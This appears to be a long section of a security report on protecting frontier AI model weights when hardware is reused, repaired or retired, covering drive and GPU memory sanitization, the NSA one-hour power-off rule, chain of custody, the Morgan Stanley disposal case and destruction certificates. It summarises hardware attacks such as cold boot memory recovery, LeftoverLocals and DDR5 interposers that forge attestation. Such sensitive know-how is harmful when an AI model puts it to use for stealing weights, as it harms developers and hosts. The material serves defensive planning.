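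Erasure is best used as a first step for drives that held frontier weights. A technician can run a cryptographic erase and a block erase while the drive is still in the server, before anyone carries it through the building. Reusing the drive inside the same facility is reasonable if the weights were also encrypted in software and the host has tested that drive model. The drive is still worth destroying when it leaves the facility, because a replacement costs little compared with the value of the weights.

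## Clearing accelerator and server memory

Accelerator memory and main memory lose their contents without power, so in principle a host can sanitize them by switching the machine off and waiting. But hosts rarely switch AI servers off when they stop jobs, restart software or hand servers to new customers, so the weights usually stay in memory until software or firmware overwrites them.

### What clears the memory, and when

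| Event | Accelerator memory | Main memory |
|---|---|---|
| A job ends | The driver takes the memory back and should overwrite it before another program gets it | The model's files can stay in the file cache |
| The server passes to another user | A reset overwrites it | The host's software clears each part before a new virtual machine gets it; on a machine that one customer rents whole, the host has to clear everything |
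| The host retires the hardware | The contents decay once the power is off | The same, except in modules with a battery or backup flash |

When the program running the model exits, the driver (the software that controls the accelerator) marks the program's memory as free, but the old contents remain until something overwrites them, much like a deleted file on a drive. NVIDIA calls this overwriting "scrubbing". *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) traces how NVIDIA's driver communicates with an H100 and lists scrubbing among the operations that pass between them. The researchers could add monitoring code to the open-source parts of the driver, but the firmware inside the GPU is closed, so an outsider can see the driver request an operation but can't inspect how the GPU carries it out.

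Before a server changes hands, the host should order a function-level reset, which restarts one device without switching off the server. According to NVIDIA's operations guide for GPUs in confidential computing mode (2025), this "resets and scrubs the GPU". The driver normally shuts down the GPU's working state when no program is using the GPU. In confidential mode, this destroys the encryption keys that the driver shares with the GPU, which then cannot start a new secure session until someone resets it. NVIDIA therefore recommends persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded. In persistence mode, the end of a job does not force a reset, so the host has to order one itself.

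Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, list cleaning the GPU's state as the last step before the confidential virtual machine shuts down, and add that the keys disappear when the virtual machine closes or the GPU resets. Losing the keys works as a cryptographic erase for main memory, which the processor encrypts with a temporary key. But the weights in HBM are probably unencrypted on current data-center GPUs, so they remain readable without the keys, and only cleaning the GPU's state removes them.

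Restarting a server does not reliably clear its main memory, because the power may stay on throughout. *Dataplant* (2019) describes an industry mechanism that clears the memory at power-off, or at the next start if the previous shutdown was not clean. A host that relies on this mechanism should check that its servers have it and that it is enabled.

These documents cover only NVIDIA's products. A host that runs models on AMD, Google or Amazon accelerators needs an equivalent written statement from the manufacturer that specifies which types of memory a reset overwrites.

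### LeftoverLocals

Some GPUs have failed to clear part of their memory between programs. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits published a flaw they called LeftoverLocals. On affected GPUs, one program could read what another had left in local memory, a small scratch area inside the processor that is separate from HBM. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT leaked about 181 megabytes for each query to a language model with seven billion parameters, enough to reconstruct the model's answer.

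The demonstration targeted a user's conversation, but software also copies pieces of the weights into local memory during the calculation, and those pieces could probably leak the same way. At 181 megabytes per query, a thief would need more than 5,500 queries to collect a one-terabyte model, even if no piece appeared twice. The thief would then have to work out where each piece belonged.

| Manufacturer | Position after the disclosure |
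|---|---|
| Apple | Fixed in the A17 and M3 chips and some older devices; the M2 MacBook Air still leaked in January 2024 |
| AMD | Planned an optional driver mode that clears local memory between programs; an administrator has to turn it on |
| Qualcomm | Firmware fix for some devices |
| Imagination | Fixed in a driver release of December 2023 |
| NVIDIA, Intel and Arm | The researchers found no leak in the devices they tested |

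AMD's entry matters most for frontier models because AMD also makes data-center accelerators and OpenAI has agreed to buy them. A host with AMD hardware should ask whether the flaw affects its particular accelerators and whether the optional mode is on. The attack requires running a program on the same GPU as the victim, so giving each developer its own accelerators also prevents it while the model is running. The host still has to clear both local memory and HBM at handover.

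### The NSA's one-hour rule

For classified hardware, the NSA's February 2026 manual accepts power removal as a way to sanitize only DRAM, SRAM (static RAM, the fast memory inside processors) and volatile FPGAs (chips that load a circuit design each time they start). Staff have to remove all power, including backup batteries. The main text says that sanitization occurs "within 60 minutes after power removal", while the reference sheet requires at least one hour. Waiting a full hour satisfies both. The reference sheet also tells staff to unplug the equipment and hold down the power button to drain the capacitors before taking it apart.

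Under the manual, removing power is not enough for any other type of RAM, such as magneto-resistive, non-volatile, ferroelectric or resistive RAM. Staff have to treat these like solid-state drives.

The waiting time is a change from earlier practice. The NSA's 2014 manual calls sanitization "instantaneous" once the power is off, and the December 2020 edition appears to have kept that wording. A site whose procedures still follow the 2020 edition may therefore have no waiting period. Waiting an hour barely delays a server's retirement, so every site should adopt it.

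Under the glossary's definition, sanitization leaves a device inoperable, but RAM sanitized by removing power still works. Power removal was already accepted in the 2014 manual, and the 2014 definition did not mention inoperability, so the wording looks like a general remark about destroying drives that was never reconciled with the rule for RAM. The RAM rule is more specific and is the better guide. A cautious security officer could still read the glossary literally, so a site should get the officer's written agreement before it plans to reuse memory.

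### Whether HBM qualifies

The manual doesn't name HBM, but its rule for DRAM should cover it. HBM is DRAM, and stacking the chips doesn't change how each cell stores data. Unlike the memory types that the manual excludes by name, HBM isn't designed to keep data without power. The rule should also cover the main memory in Venado's Grace Hopper modules, which is another form of DRAM.

The next condition is that all power is removed. Shutting down the operating system is not enough, because a server that looks off still feeds standby power to its management controller and possibly to other parts. The host has to unplug every power cable or take the server off the rack's shared power rail, and also check for batteries.

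Some main memory modules combine DRAM with flash and a backup power source. When the power fails, these modules copy the DRAM's contents to the flash, so unplugging the server creates a lasting copy of whatever was in memory. The host should identify these modules from the parts list before unplugging the server, and treat them as solid-state drives.

HBM can meet these conditions, but the whole accelerator board cannot, because it also carries flash for its firmware. Gu and colleagues note that a small non-volatile chip attached to the GPU can store the confidential-mode setting, so software can make changes on the board that survive a power cut. A classified facility therefore has to consider whether the chip could hold a password, a key or other hidden data.

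A facility could base its handling of a mixed board on the manual's procedure for laser printers. Staff remove the printer's non-volatile memory, sanitize it by the rule for solid-state devices, and treat the remaining parts separately. Similarly, the facility could remove power from the HBM and destroy the board's flash chips. This approach rests only on an analogy, and the facility's security official has to approve it.

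### How long memory keeps data

DRAM keeps its contents for seconds after losing power, and for much longer when cold. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman et al., 2008) measured this decay in several computers. At normal operating temperatures, the memory lost all its data within about 2.5 to 35 seconds, generally faster in newer machines. When the chips were cooled to about −50 °C with an upturned can of compressed air, less than 1 percent of the bits had decayed after ten minutes without power. In a module kept in liquid nitrogen, 0.17 percent had decayed after an hour.

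In a cold boot attack, an attacker uses this delay to restart the machine with different software or move a memory module to another computer. Once the power is back, the memory refreshes again and the decay stops.

The NSA's one-hour wait is about 100 times as long as the slowest decay that Halderman's team measured without cooling. But the liquid nitrogen result shows that data can survive the hour if someone keeps the memory cold enough, and the manual sets no temperature. The rule therefore works for a host that wants to clear its memory, but the host also has to control who can reach the machine during that hour.

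*Experimental Characterization, Optimization, and Recovery of Data Retention Errors* (2018) explains that the time a DRAM cell holds its data falls exponentially as the temperature rises. An accelerator that has just stopped running is hot, so the data in its HBM should decay quickly.

Newer DRAM still has this problem. Chips normally refresh every 32 or 64 milliseconds, but most cells keep their data correctly for much longer, according to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023). Modern processors scramble data on the way to memory, but Yitbarek, Austin and colleagues showed in 2017 that an attacker could undo the scrambling on DDR3 and DDR4 memory. Full encryption with a key that never leaves the processor is a much better defense.

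There appears to be no published measurement of how long HBM keeps data with the power off. The closest evidence comes from studies of running chips. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023) tested six chips of an older generation, HBM2, and had to prevent charge loss from distorting its results, as studies of ordinary DRAM do. Another group has estimated the temperature of HBM2 from its retention errors, which suggests that heat speeds up data loss in HBM as it does in ordinary DRAM. It is reasonable to expect data in unpowered HBM to decay within seconds or minutes at room temperature, but this is an inference. A manufacturer could easily measure the decay time, and large customers should ask for that measurement.

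A cold boot attack on HBM would also be harder, because the memory shares a package with the processor and the thief can't unplug it. *DeepFreeze* (2021), a study of AI models on small devices, points out that an attacker can sometimes exploit a weak startup sequence when the memory can't be removed. On an NVIDIA accelerator, this would mean chilling the whole package and restarting it with software that skips the scrub, although the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

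Some newer attacks get around one of these obstacles. *Chypothermia* (2026) describes reading memory in extreme cold by physically observing the chip, without running any code on it. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) discusses Volt Boot, which fully recovers data from SRAM by keeping the memory powered while the rest of the chip shuts down. Neither attack targets HBM, but Volt Boot illustrates why the NSA insists on removing every source of power.

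Data might also leave a permanent mark on the hardware, though this worry is more speculative. Transistors age slightly differently depending on the values they hold, and researchers have used this to recover old data from programmable chips in the cloud. Unlike most data, weights sit unchanged in memory for weeks or months. Recovering a usable model from faint traces in HBM still seems very unlikely, since the thief would have to read hundreds of billions of values. Overwriting the memory with random data before shutdown is still worth doing, because it takes seconds and also protects against a failed scrub.

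### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing is meant to keep the host's administrators from reading a customer's data while a program is using it. The processor runs the customer's virtual machine in a protected area and encrypts the virtual machine's main memory. NVIDIA's version extends the protected area to the GPU and encrypts the traffic between the processor and the GPU. The developer checks an attestation report, a signed statement from the hardware about its identity and configuration, before releasing the key to the weights.

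The links between GPUs were unencrypted in eight-GPU Hopper systems, such as those with H100s. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the B200 and B300 support encrypted links among up to eight GPUs. The company's newer Vera Rubin rack extends this protection to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

Sources disagree about whether the GPU also encrypts HBM. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs control access to HBM but store the weights there unencrypted, because encryption would slow down every calculation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, introduces HBM encryption, but its researchers could not test this because no cloud provider yet offered the B100 in confidential mode. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) support *CloakLM*, since they mention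 memory encryption for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the processor package, but not for the B200. Until NVIDIA documents otherwise, a host should assume that anyone who gets past the access controls can read the weights.

Jain and colleagues also explain why raw memory would be useful to a thief. Popular software stores weights in large, continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, which reveals where each layer begins. Their software shuffles the layout to make a stolen copy harder to reassemble, but this does not replace encrypting or clearing the memory.

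Performance is now a weak reason to leave confidential mode off. Jain and colleagues cite a delay of about 10 to 20 percent and say that most models run without the protection. In NVIDIA's newer test on B300s, with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, throughput fell by 1 to 7.5 percent. NVIDIA has an interest in reporting a small drop, but it published the full range and the test setup.

Limited availability is a bigger obstacle. In early 2026, elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* found that only NVIDIA's accelerators had this protection on the chip. A Google representative had confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that the company's TPUs lacked it. Anthropic runs Claude on Google and Amazon chips as well as NVIDIA's, so it can't rely on the same protection everywhere.

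### The 2025 attacks on server memory

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 showed that someone with access to the server can cheaply defeat the processor's half of this protection. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the motherboard.

| Attack | Memory | Reported cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Bypassed Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, two forms of processor protection |
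| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted a key that Intel's SGX uses to sign attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD servers and undermined attestation for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs |

A team led by KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a partner company developed the other two attacks. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to withstand this kind of physical attack.

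TEE.fail is the most relevant attack for frontier models, because current AI servers use DDR5. With a stolen signing key, a dishonest host could forge a report that a machine is protected, without tampering with the GPU. The developer would check the report, find nothing wrong and send the decryption key for its weights to an unprotected machine.

These results contradict one of NVIDIA's stated aims. Two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against interposers on main memory among the goals of confidential computing. They excluded "sophisticated physical attacks", but a device that costs less than $1,000 is hard to describe as sophisticated. Gu and colleagues excluded attacks that open the package to probe HBM, which is more reasonable because such an attempt is likely to destroy the chip.

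HBM has no socket for an interposer, so it is better protected against physical attack than main memory, even though it is probably unencrypted. Confidential computing is still worth using against remote attackers and administrators who can't enter the data hall, but the developer depends on rack locks, seals and supervision for protection against a technician who can open the server. RAND's SL4 security level is stricter and requires confidential computing to include protection against physical attacks.

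### Reusing or destroying an accelerator

Accelerators cost far more than drives, so automatic destruction is harder to justify. A new H100 sold for roughly $30,000 to $40,000 in early 2026. The 256 accelerators in the earlier example, which ran 32 copies of one model, would cost about $8 million to $10 million new. Used accelerators sell for less, but if these kept a fifth of their value, destroying them would still waste $1.5 million to $2 million.

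If the weights are the only concern, destroying an accelerator adds almost no protection. After an hour without power at room temperature, the HBM should hold nothing a thief could read, and the flash on the board is too small to matter. A commercial host can reasonably reuse or sell its accelerators after overwriting the memory, resetting the GPU and leaving it unpowered for that hour. The host should also reinstall the manufacturer's signed firmware to protect the next owner from anything a previous user left behind.

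A faulty accelerator is easier to handle than a faulty drive because its HBM loses its contents without power, even if the GPU no longer responds to commands.

Classified hardware needs different handling because the board's flash could hold government data, even if only in tiny amounts. Reusing the accelerator in another system at the same classification level avoids this problem and is usually the best choice while the accelerator is still useful. If the board has to leave the classified environment, the facility can ask for approval to remove and destroy the flash chips. A qualified workshop must then fit new chips with valid firmware before the board will work again, which is probably practical only for large batches. Without approval, the facility should destroy the whole board. A developer has little reason to object to either course, provided the facility can show that the HBM had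 no power for an hour before anyone moved the board.

### Checklist

For a change of user, the host needs only the first four steps. Retirement requires all nine.

1. Stop the model and confirm that no program still holds accelerator memory.
2. Overwrite the accelerator memory with random data if the software allows it.
3. Reset every accelerator and record the result against its serial number.
4. Clear the file cache and the rest of main memory. Don't let the server hibernate, because hibernation writes the contents of memory to a drive.
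5. Check the parts list for batteries, modules with backup flash and any RAM that keeps data without power.
6. Shut the server down, disconnect every source of power, remove the backup batteries and hold down the power button.
7. Keep the server at room temperature in a locked area for at least an hour, and record the start and end times.
8. Sanitize or destroy the non-volatile parts under their own rules.
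9. Get the security official's written approval before a classified accelerator leaves for reuse elsewhere.

Simple measurements often reveal incomplete clearing. If an idle accelerator reports many gigabytes in use, a program is probably still attached to it. A file cache of several hundred gigabytes after the model has stopped may contain its weights. If the log shows seven resets on a server with eight accelerators, someone should find out whether the eighth was reset. If the management controller still responds over the network during the hour without power, the server is still plugged in.

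The host can also test the process by filling a spare server's memory with a known pattern, running the normal handover procedure and looking for the pattern afterwards. It should repeat the test after each driver or firmware update, since an update can change what a reset clears. For retired equipment, the best evidence is the recorded times of shutdown and removal. If a technician logged the shutdown at 14:00 and the board left the room at 14:20, nobody completed the required one-hour wait, even if the form is marked complete.

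## Tracking parts that leave before the planned end

Many parts leave a data center long before anyone retires the machine. Drives fail, manufacturers and leasing companies want their hardware back, and hosts move or sell equipment. These departures are harder to control than a planned retirement because they happen one at a time, and the technician is usually focused on getting the server running again.

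### How many parts leave each year

Suppose a host has 1,000 servers, each with eight solid-state drives (SSDs) that hold weights, and 2,000 hard disks in shared storage. Backblaze, a storage company that publishes failure statistics for its own drives, reported an annual failure rate of 1.57 percent for hard disks in 2024. It had earlier reported about 1 percent for SSDs. At those rates the host would remove about 80 SSDs and 31 hard disks a year, or roughly two drives a week.

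Accelerators probably fail more often. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and another 72 from faults in their HBM. If each interruption had required a replacement, the annual replacement rate would be about 9 percent, or some 700 GPUs a year in this fleet. Actual removals are likely to be lower, because a reset fixes some faults.

Over five years, the host would remove about 550 failed drives. If it tracked 99 percent of them, it would still lose track of five or six. Microsoft typically shreds two million hard drives a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft uses robots to disassemble and recycle HDDs*. At that volume, losing track of one in 10,000 would mean 200 drives a year.

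### NIST's line on control

Under NIST's July 2025 draft, a part stays within the host's control if it is repaired on the host's own site under the host's supervision, or sent out for repair under a confidentiality contract. A part given up in a warranty exchange leaves the host's control. Control can also pass to someone else when the host sells equipment or returns leased equipment.

The rule for off-site repairs is too lenient for hardware that holds weights. A confidentiality clause lets the host sue a repair company, but it doesn't stop one of the company's employees from copying a drive. A developer should ask the host to sanitize every part before it leaves the building, whatever the repair contract says.

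The host also needs a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each part and when. NIST recommends recording a device when it enters the organization, when it leaves the place where it was last used, and when it reaches the sanitization site. A host that keeps only the last record can prove that it sanitized the drives that arrived, but can't tell how many others never arrived.

### A failed drive, from slot to shredder

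An erase command works only if the drive's controller can carry it out. If the controller or its power circuit fails while the flash chips stay intact, the weights remain on the chips and the host can't erase them. Some worn-out SSDs switch to a read-only mode to protect their contents. In that mode, the drive may reject an erase command, but anyone can still copy the weights. Other faults are intermittent, so a drive that didn't respond in one server may work normally in the next.

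"Failed" is therefore a maintenance status and tells the host nothing about whether the data are gone. A sound procedure looks like this:

1. The host opens a ticket with the drive's serial number, server and slot. The drive stays in the locked rack.
2. A technician tries to erase it there and records the result. If the command fails, the ticket marks the drive as unsanitized.
3. The technician removes the drive in front of a second person, scans it, and seals it in a numbered bag.
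4. A custodian from the security team, who does no repairs, checks the serial number, signs for the bag and locks it in a cage inside the secure area.
5. On a fixed date, the custodian takes the drives to the shredder or disintegrator, and both the custodian and the operator count them.
6. The custodian adds the destruction record to the inventory and only then closes the drive's entry.

The fixed date matters because drives accumulate in the cages. In the example fleet, a host that destroyed drives once a year would have about 110 waiting by the end of the year, and a thief could carry them much more easily than a rack.

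### Warranty returns and the right to keep a part

Under an ordinary warranty, the manufacturer replaces the failed part and expects the old one back. It often ships the replacement first and bills the customer if the old part doesn't arrive within a few weeks. That deadline pressures technicians to send the part before anyone has sanitized it. The host can guard against this by having the custodian hold the return labels until there is a sanitization record.

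Several manufacturers sell the right to keep failed parts. Dell's Keep Your Hard Drive and HPE's Defective Media Retention let customers keep a failed drive without paying for its replacement, and both companies offer versions that cover other components. These contracts determine who owns the part but don't include sanitizing it. Dell's *Data Sanitization and Data Destruction Services* lists that work separately, including on-site shredding and erasure, the latter for hardware being returned.

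In a cloud region, the host bought the hardware and holds the right to keep a part, so the developer needs its own agreement with the host. One model is guidance from Britain's Ministry of Justice, which calls for agreed procedures that establish a chain of custody. It also calls for the cloud provider to deliver disks holding the ministry's data, if the ministry requires it, so that the ministry can destroy them. A developer might get similar terms for dedicated drives, but a host is unlikely to agree to them for drives that also hold other customers' data.

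Microsoft says it securely erases or destroys a failed disk before returning it to the manufacturer, and that it completely overwrites the data. It cannot overwrite a dead drive, so it must destroy the drive to keep this promise. A developer should ask Microsoft to confirm that it never returns a drive that failed its erase command.

Overwriting a classified drive is not sufficient for releasing it to a vendor, according to the Defense Department checklist in STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025), which treats improper disposal as a high-severity finding. A classified facility therefore needs the right to keep every part with flash memory, including accelerator boards, or the budget to pay full price for replacements.

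For an unclassified accelerator, the hour without power is enough to clear the HBM. Other storage that leaves with the accelerator is a greater danger. In some dense systems, technicians replace a whole tray that also contains boot drives, data drives or a DPU with its own storage. Someone has to check the tray against the parts list and remove those parts before it leaves. The manufacturer will also want diagnostic files, which the host should check for memory dumps before sending.

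### Leases, moves and sales

| Reason for leaving | What happens first | Who holds the part | Record that closes the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator warranty return | The host leaves it unpowered for an hour and removes attached storage | Technician, custodian, carrier, manufacturer | Power-off record and the manufacturer's receipt, with the same serial number |
| End of a lease | The host destroys the drives, or erases them if the lease requires their return | Custodian until the leasing company's carrier signs | A sanitization record for each drive and the leasing company's receipt |
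| Move to another building | The host erases the weights, or seals the drives in a locked container | Two employees throughout the journey | The receiving site's count, by serial number |
| Sale | The host sanitizes the part and checks the result | Custodian until the check is complete, then the sales team and the buyer | Sanitization record and bill of sale, with the same serial number |

The lease problem is easiest to solve before signing, with a term that lets the host return servers without drives for a set price. This avoids a dispute years later. Google Cloud tells operators of the appliance it installs on customers' premises to save the erase report in a tracking system before deleting it from the machine, because a record that exists only on the hardware leaves with it when it is returned.

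A move is safest if the drives travel empty and the developer delivers the weights again. If that isn't practical, the procedure in Microsoft's *Datacenter asset management* is a reasonable alternative. Microsoft locks and seals the container, the carrier's approved staff watch it being opened at the destination, and the recipients count the contents and confirm receipt. Two members of the operations team supervise media outside the secure area.

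Microsoft's *Four pillars of a successful circular datacenter hardware program* (2025) explains that some manufacturers' contracts forbid the resale of certain parts until their warranty support expires, so the company may store them until then. It sells other parts to the highest bidder among approved buyers. Microsoft reused more than 3.2 million components in its 2024 financial year, counting both internal reuse and sales.

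Microsoft also requires buyers to document what happened to each batch, and checks their figures for anomalies. But it calculates its reuse and recycling rate by weight, which suits an environmental target but won't reveal a missing drive, because one drive weighs too little to show up in the total for a pallet. A developer that receives a disposal report in kilograms should ask for the list of serial numbers.

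When a count doesn't match, the host should report the missing part as lost that day. The Government of Ontario's *Disposal, Loss and Incident Reporting of Computerized Devices and Digital Storage Media* covers disposal and loss in one standard, including whom to notify. A hosting contract should also cover both and name a person at the developer to notify, because the developer may need to decide quickly whether to change encryption keys.

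### What the main cloud hosts publish

Amazon promises to keep media under its control until it has sanitized them, which is weaker than promising to keep them on site. According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, an inventory system tracks each asset's owner, location and status, and the company treats drives with customer data as critical throughout their lives. External auditors may test how it disposes of media. Amazon's *How AWS data centers reuse retired hardware* describes sanitizing functional racks and components before shipping them to a regional processing hub. Failed drives are a harder case, and a developer should get Amazon to state in writing whether it also sanitizes those before they leave the site.

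Microsoft has given different accounts of where it disposes of devices. A moderator on its support forum, answering Puli's *How does Azure delete the data* (2021), wrote that each data center sanitizes and disposes of failed and retired devices on site. According to the asset management page, only some equipment must be destroyed on site, depending on its classification, and the rest may travel to a destruction vendor under continuous escort. So some drives can leave a Microsoft site with their data still on them, and the developer should ask which classification its drives have.

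Microsoft is stricter with subcontractors. Its *Understand subprocessor offboarding* requires those that must destroy customer information to incinerate or shred all the digital media involved. A contract should still specify the particle size for shredding.

Google tracks storage equipment with barcodes and asset tags from purchase to destruction, and uses metal detectors and cameras to stop anyone from removing it without permission. According to Google Cloud (2024), staff overwrite a retired drive with zeros and check it in several steps. They store any drive they can't erase until they can crush or shred it. The description suggests that this happens at the data center, but Google doesn't commit to that.

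Part of that account is now out of date. Pescitelli (2025) announced in *The future of media sanitization at Google* that the company would begin replacing overwriting with cryptographic erase in November 2025. Drives have become too large and complex for the old process, and Google had been destroying a significant number each year because they failed its checks. The new method should let it reuse more of them. It could also help with dead drives, if Google can delete the keys even when the drive doesn't respond. The developer's risk moves from the drive to the key system. Pescitelli mentions independent checks on key deletion but doesn't describe them in detail.

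### How Morgan Stanley lost its drives

The best-documented failure of this kind began in 2016, when Morgan Stanley's brokerage business closed two data centers, in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what followed. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

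Morgan Stanley hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data. The mover had bid jointly with a specialist, which was supposed to wipe and resell the devices, with 60 to 70 percent of the proceeds going to Morgan Stanley. Early in the project, the mover dropped the specialist and started selling devices to another company, which Morgan Stanley had never vetted. The buyer thought someone had already wiped them. Morgan Stanley continued to pay the mover's charges for wiping.

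The project covered about 4,900 devices, many of which held no data. The rest included 53 storage arrays with about 1,000 hard drives. These arrays spread each file over several drives, so a thief needs most of the set in the right order. Morgan Stanley's rules advised against transporting several drives from one array together unless the transport was secure. The mover took the drives still in their shelves, and the buyer resold the shelves with the drives inside. Shared storage often spreads model weights over drives in much the same way, so whoever bought a complete shelf could get a complete model.

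Morgan Stanley learned in October 2017 that some of its drives had been resold with readable data, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed to say he had bought them in an online auction. He suggested the firm get "some kind of verification of data destruction from the vendors you sell equipment to". In 2021 the firm recovered another 14 drives, 13 of which held a total of at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. Most of the drives are still missing.

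Separately, when the firm replaced equipment in its branches, it could not find 42 devices that cached fragments of recently opened documents. The devices could encrypt data, but nobody turned the feature on until 2018. Even then, a manufacturer's flaw meant that it encrypted only new data, so some older files stayed readable.

| Failure | Record that would have exposed it |
|---|---|
| The mover dropped the wiping specialist | The specialist's tracking database, which Morgan Stanley could open at any time but never monitored |
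| The mover sold drives with data on them | The buyer's certificates, which recorded only that it had taken possession |
| Morgan Stanley paid for wiping that nobody did | Invoices matched to a wiping record for each serial number |
| 8,000 backup tapes went to the unvetted buyer | A signed receipt at each handover; the only evidence of destruction is an email sent about 18 months later |
| 42 branch devices disappeared | A regular count against the inventory |
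| Encryption was off, then incomplete | A status report for each device and a test that tried to read old files |

Most of these records already existed or would have cost little to create. The mover forwarded the buyer's certificates to Morgan Stanley and called them certificates of destruction. Anyone who read one would have seen that it carried an unfamiliar company's letterhead and did not record any destruction. Instead, Morgan Stanley lowered its risk rating for the mover from moderate to low in May 2017.

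Even detailed records may not match if the parties haven't agreed which serial number to record. For a 2017 job in New Jersey, the mover's certificate listed 61 servers but not their 244 drives. When Morgan Stanley asked for the drives' serial numbers, the mover's new list didn't match Morgan Stanley's. Each drive had several serial numbers, and the two companies had recorded different ones. The drives no longer existed, so Morgan Stanley had to reconcile the lists with the manufacturers. A host and a developer can avoid this by choosing one number, such as the one the drive reports to the server, and testing it on a few drives in advance.

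The penalties were much larger than the savings could have been. OCC (2020), from the regulator of national banks, announced a $60 million penalty against two Morgan Stanley banks for overseeing the contractor poorly and keeping an inadequate inventory of the data on the devices. The SEC added a $35 million penalty in 2022. Resource Recycling, a trade publication, reports that the firm also agreed to a $68.2 million settlement with customers and had to hire an outside company to look for the lost devices.

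These penalties enforced rules that protect customers' information. No comparable rule requires a host to tell a developer that a drive holding its weights has gone missing, so the contract has to require it. The bank learned of its loss from an honest buyer, but someone who recognized a frontier model on a second-hand drive would have good reasons not to report it.

### Emergencies

The NSA manual covers only routine sanitization for disposal or recycling. It leaves emergencies to CNSSI 4004.1, a 2008 instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems on destroying and protecting classified material and encryption equipment. This division makes sense because the manual's methods require a furnace or an approved machine, and a review before the remains can leave. In a fire or an attack, people may have to use a weaker method that they can finish in time.

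The manual gives only the instruction's title and date, but the Navy's public manual on encryption keys, EKMS-1, shows how such plans work. In a natural disaster, staff mainly try to lock the material up or move it, but under hostile attack they may have to destroy it, starting with the keys. Destroying keys first also suits a data center with encrypted weights, because staff can destroy a few key stores much faster than thousands of drives.

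The times below are rough estimates for the 8,000 SSDs in the example fleet.

| Technique | Time | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the encryption keys | Seconds | Access to every copy of the keys |
| Send erase commands to all drives | Seconds to minutes, in parallel | Power, a working network and responsive drives |
| Overwrite all drives | About 20 minutes at 3 gigabytes a second | The same, for longer |
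| Disintegrate all drives | About 67 hours at 30 seconds each, plus removal | Power, staff and a machine on site |
| Clear accelerator and main memory | One hour under the NSA's rule | No power at all |

Hard disks take much longer to overwrite. A 20-terabyte disk that writes 250 megabytes a second needs about 22 hours.

Drives need power to erase themselves, while memory needs to lose power to clear, so staff should destroy the keys, send the erase commands, wait for the results and then cut the power. If they cut the power first by reflex, they would clear the memory but leave every drive intact. The plan also has to specify who may order this procedure, since a false alarm could shut down a working service.

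A data center can lose power before staff have erased its drives. On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported that at one site in the Emirates, the fire department shut off both the main power and the generators while it fought the fire. With the power off, nobody could have sent the drives an erase command. Weights that are already encrypted, with keys held in another building, are much safer in this situation because someone far away can still destroy the keys.

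In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon took 647 systems offline and destroyed a storage system with 858 terabytes of officials' files. But fire doesn't reliably sanitize drives, because it can ruin a server without heating every flash chip inside it above the 500 °C that the NSA requires. Water from the hoses doesn't erase flash either. After a fire, firefighters, insurers and salvage crews walk through a building whose locks and cameras may no longer work. The host should post guards as soon as it is safe, work from a copy of the inventory kept elsewhere, and treat each drive as unsanitized until someone has found it and destroyed what is left.

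## Certifying destruction to a developer who cannot enter

When a host destroys a drive that held weights, a developer who cannot enter the site has to learn about it from someone else. In a classified facility, the people who destroy the drive and most of those who check their work answer to the host or the government. They have no duty to report to the developer unless a contract creates one.

### Who signs and what the signature proves

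In a commercial region, an employee of the host or its disposal contractor usually signs the certificate. In a classified facility, the staff who did the work and the system's security officer sign it. A signature shows that a named person accepts responsibility for the statement, so the developer knows whom to question and has a basis for a claim if the statement is false, but it is much weaker evidence that the statement is true. The developer also has to check what the certificate states. The certificates that Morgan Stanley received recorded only that a buyer had taken possession of its equipment.

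NIST divides the checking into two steps, verification and validation, and NIST's final guidelines keep both, according to BitRaser. Verification means checking whether the sanitization completed successfully. Someone inspects the remains if the host destroyed the drive, or reads the tool's completion status and looks for errors if the host erased it. Validation is the decision that the sanitization protected the data well enough.

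An operation can pass verification and still fail validation. A degausser may run perfectly on an SSD, for example, and leave all the data in place. NIST also gives the example of a shredder that finishes normally but leaves pieces 50 percent larger than the organization accepts. Validation can also fail for reasons unrelated to the drive, such as an unqualified operator or a badly calibrated machine.

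The developer has more at stake in validation than in verification. Under NIST's draft, the organization that validates the result also accepts the remaining risk. Here that organization is the host, which would lose far less than the developer if someone recovered the weights. The contract can limit the host's discretion by fixing the technique and the largest acceptable particle size in advance, so that whoever validates the result compares the debris with that size.

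### The certificate of sanitization

NIST's draft calls for a paper or electronic certificate for each sanitized device. The table shows the certificate's fields filled in for an invented drive from a commercial region.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer and model | Example Storage ES-3840 |
| Serial number | EX7K004417, as the drive reports it to the server |
| Host's property number | DC4-118820 |
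| Media type | Flash memory |
| Media source | Server 17, data slot 3 |
| Category before sanitization (optional) | High |
| Method | Destroy |
| Technique | Block erase in the server, then disintegration to 2 millimeters |
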